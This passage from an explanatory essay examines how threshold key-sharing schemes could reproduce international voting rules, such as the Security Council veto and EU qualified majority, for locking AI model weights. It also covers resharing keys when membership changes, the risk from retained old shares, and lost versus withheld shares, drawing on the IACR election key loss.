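A single lock can reproduce the Security Council rule if the five permanent states get four key shares each, the other four get one each, and release takes 21 of the 24. If one permanent state refuses, the others have only 20. But if a tenth state joins with one share and the threshold stays at 21, any nine states can release the weights without the tenth, so the five permanent states lose their vetoes even though nobody voted to remove them.

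A combined scheme avoids this accident. The dealer again splits the key into random numbers that add up to it, this time six. Each permanent state gets a different one of the first five, and each of the other four states gets a copy of the sixth. A tenth state gets another copy of the sixth number. If the rule required several of the other states, the dealer would split the sixth number among them with Shamir's method.

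For the EU-style rule, a combined scheme is the only choice, because no division of key shares in a single lock can reproduce it. Consider two groups of states that both qualify:

- The first has 31, 20, 12, 4 and 3 percent, which makes five states with 70 percent.
- The second has 31, 12, 10, 8 and 5 percent, which makes five states with 66 percent.

Both groups stop qualifying if the state with 10 percent moves from the second group to the first and the states with 4 and 3 percent move the other way. The first group then has 73 percent of the votes but only four states, while the second has six states but only 63 percent of the votes.

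The exchange leaves the two groups' combined total of key shares unchanged, however many each state holds. Each group had enough shares to open the lock before the exchange, so together they had at least twice the threshold. They still do afterwards, so at least one of them can open a lock that should stay shut under the rule. The founders would have to combine two locks, as in the EU example.

### New members and old key shares

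States can admit a new member or change a member's votes by amending a treaty, but making the same change to a lock requires new key shares and usually a new curve. The dealer could give a newcomer another point on the old curve, but the number of shares needed to open the lock would stay the same. If three states joined a 6-of-9 lock this way, it would become 6-of-12, and two separate groups of six could each open it. To keep a two-thirds rule, the founders would have to move to 8-of-12, which requires a new curve.

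Existing holders can make this change without a dealer, without showing each other their shares, and without putting the key together. In the earlier example, the key was 5, and states A and B held 8 and 11. The key equals twice A's share minus B's, or 16 − 11. To create a 3-of-4 lock, A hides its 16 on a new curve, 16 + x + 2x², and B hides its −11 on another, −11 + 4x − x². Each sends one value from its curve to each of four new holders. The first receives 19 from A and −8 from B, and adds them to get 11. The others get 19, 29 and 41 in the same way. These numbers lie on the curve 5 + 5x + x², which crosses the vertical axis at 5, so any three of them recover the key.

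*Pivot* (2026) describes a working version of this method for computers that share a secret key, in which each old holder must prove that it used its real share. Without that check, A could start from 17 instead of 16. The new shares would still fit together, but they would produce the wrong key, 6, which would not unlock the weights.

Any group that can recover the key can also split it again, so reissuing the shares takes the same number of states as opening the lock. Six states in a 6-of-9 lock could therefore issue new shares to themselves and leave out the other three. The IMF and the UN make it harder to amend their founding treaties than to make ordinary decisions, but a lock can't offer the same protection.

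Old shares are also a problem. According to *ELSA* (2018), a design for long-term storage, holders can no longer combine old shares with new ones after this kind of refresh. But old shares still work with one another as long as the key stays the same. Nobody can check that a state has deleted every copy of its old share, and if six states secretly kept theirs, they could open the file years after some of them had left.

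The group could re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but that would not protect copies of the old encrypted file. This matters most where membership rotates. The Security Council replaces five of its elected members every year, so a lock that copied its membership would have dozens of former holders within a decade. The permanent members' shares would limit the danger, but a lock without vetoes would lack this protection.

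If too few holders agree to reissue the shares, the old division remains in force. A holder who can block release alone can therefore also block a reissue that would remove that veto, much as China can block changes that would end its veto in the AIIB.

### Lost shares and refused shares

In autumn 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election but could not count the votes. It used a voting system called Helios and gave parts of the decryption key to three trustees. All three had to take part, so that no two could collude to read members' votes or influence the outcome. IACR (2025) announced on 21 November that one trustee had permanently lost the private key in what it called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". heise online's *WTF* reported that seven posts were at stake.

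IACR cancelled the election and started another the same day, to run until 20 December. The trustee resigned. IACR said it would adopt a 2-of-3 rule and give trustees written instructions for looking after their keys. Readers of Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that a 2-of-3 rule would allow the collusion that the original rule was meant to prevent. One suggested 3-of-5, which protects better against both collusion and loss, because two trustees could not decrypt the votes by themselves and two could lose their keys without stopping the count. In general, an m-of-n lock withstands n − m lost shares and m − 1 dishonest holders. The founders can increase both tolerances if they find more holders, although each one is also another target for thieves.

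The association could ask its members to vote again, but the owners of an encrypted model might have to spend billions retraining it.

International organizations rarely lose a vote permanently. If a delegate falls ill or a government collapses, the state keeps its vote, and somebody will eventually be entitled to cast it. A lost key share cannot be recovered, but the number of shares needed to unlock the weights stays the same. After one loss, a 6-of-9 scheme becomes 6-of-8, and three states can block access instead of four. After three losses, it becomes 6-of-6, and every remaining holder has a veto.

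A holder with a sole veto can also make the weights permanently inaccessible through carelessness. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine states has a 2 percent chance each year of permanently losing its shares, and that nobody replaces them. The chance of losing access to the weights within ten years is about 64 percent under the Security Council rule and about 6 percent with equal shares at 6-of-9. If the holders checked every year and reissued any missing shares, the 6-of-9 risk would fall to roughly one in 5,000. Reissuing would not help under the Security Council rule, because the remaining holders could not reissue anything once a permanent state lost its share. Each state could keep backup copies, but thieves would have more copies to target.

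PTI, which operates the root key, plans for the loss of key shares. Besides the officers who activate its devices, it relies on seven people who hold shares of a separate key that protects the backups. Any five of them can recover that key. PTI requires each holder to prove once a year that they still have their share. It also requires written procedures for losing two to four shares, for losing more than four, and for a meeting that too few people can attend. If three shares were lost, the remaining four holders could not recover the backup key, but PTI would normally still have working copies of the root key in its devices. A lock on model weights could have a similar reserve only if the founders trusted somebody to keep it.

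Yearly checks would also make it harder for a state to disguise a refusal as a loss. The two look the same from outside. The association's election page showed which trustee had not supplied a share, but not why. A government that wanted to block a release without offending its partners might say that its device had failed. One that had lost its share might pretend to refuse, and even demand a concession in return for consent it could no longer give.

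If the holders can establish that a share is lost, they can replace it as long as enough other shares remain. But replacing a share that a state still has and is refusing to use would amount to overruling that state. The founders would need to agree in advance on who decides whether a share is lost or withheld, and on how long a holder may stay silent before the others treat its share as lost.

A holder can also destroy its share on purpose. A government that votes no can change its mind the following year, or its successor can reverse the policy. But if four of the nine states destroyed their shares, a 6-of-9 lock would be impossible to open even if all nine later wanted to open it, unless somebody had kept a copy.
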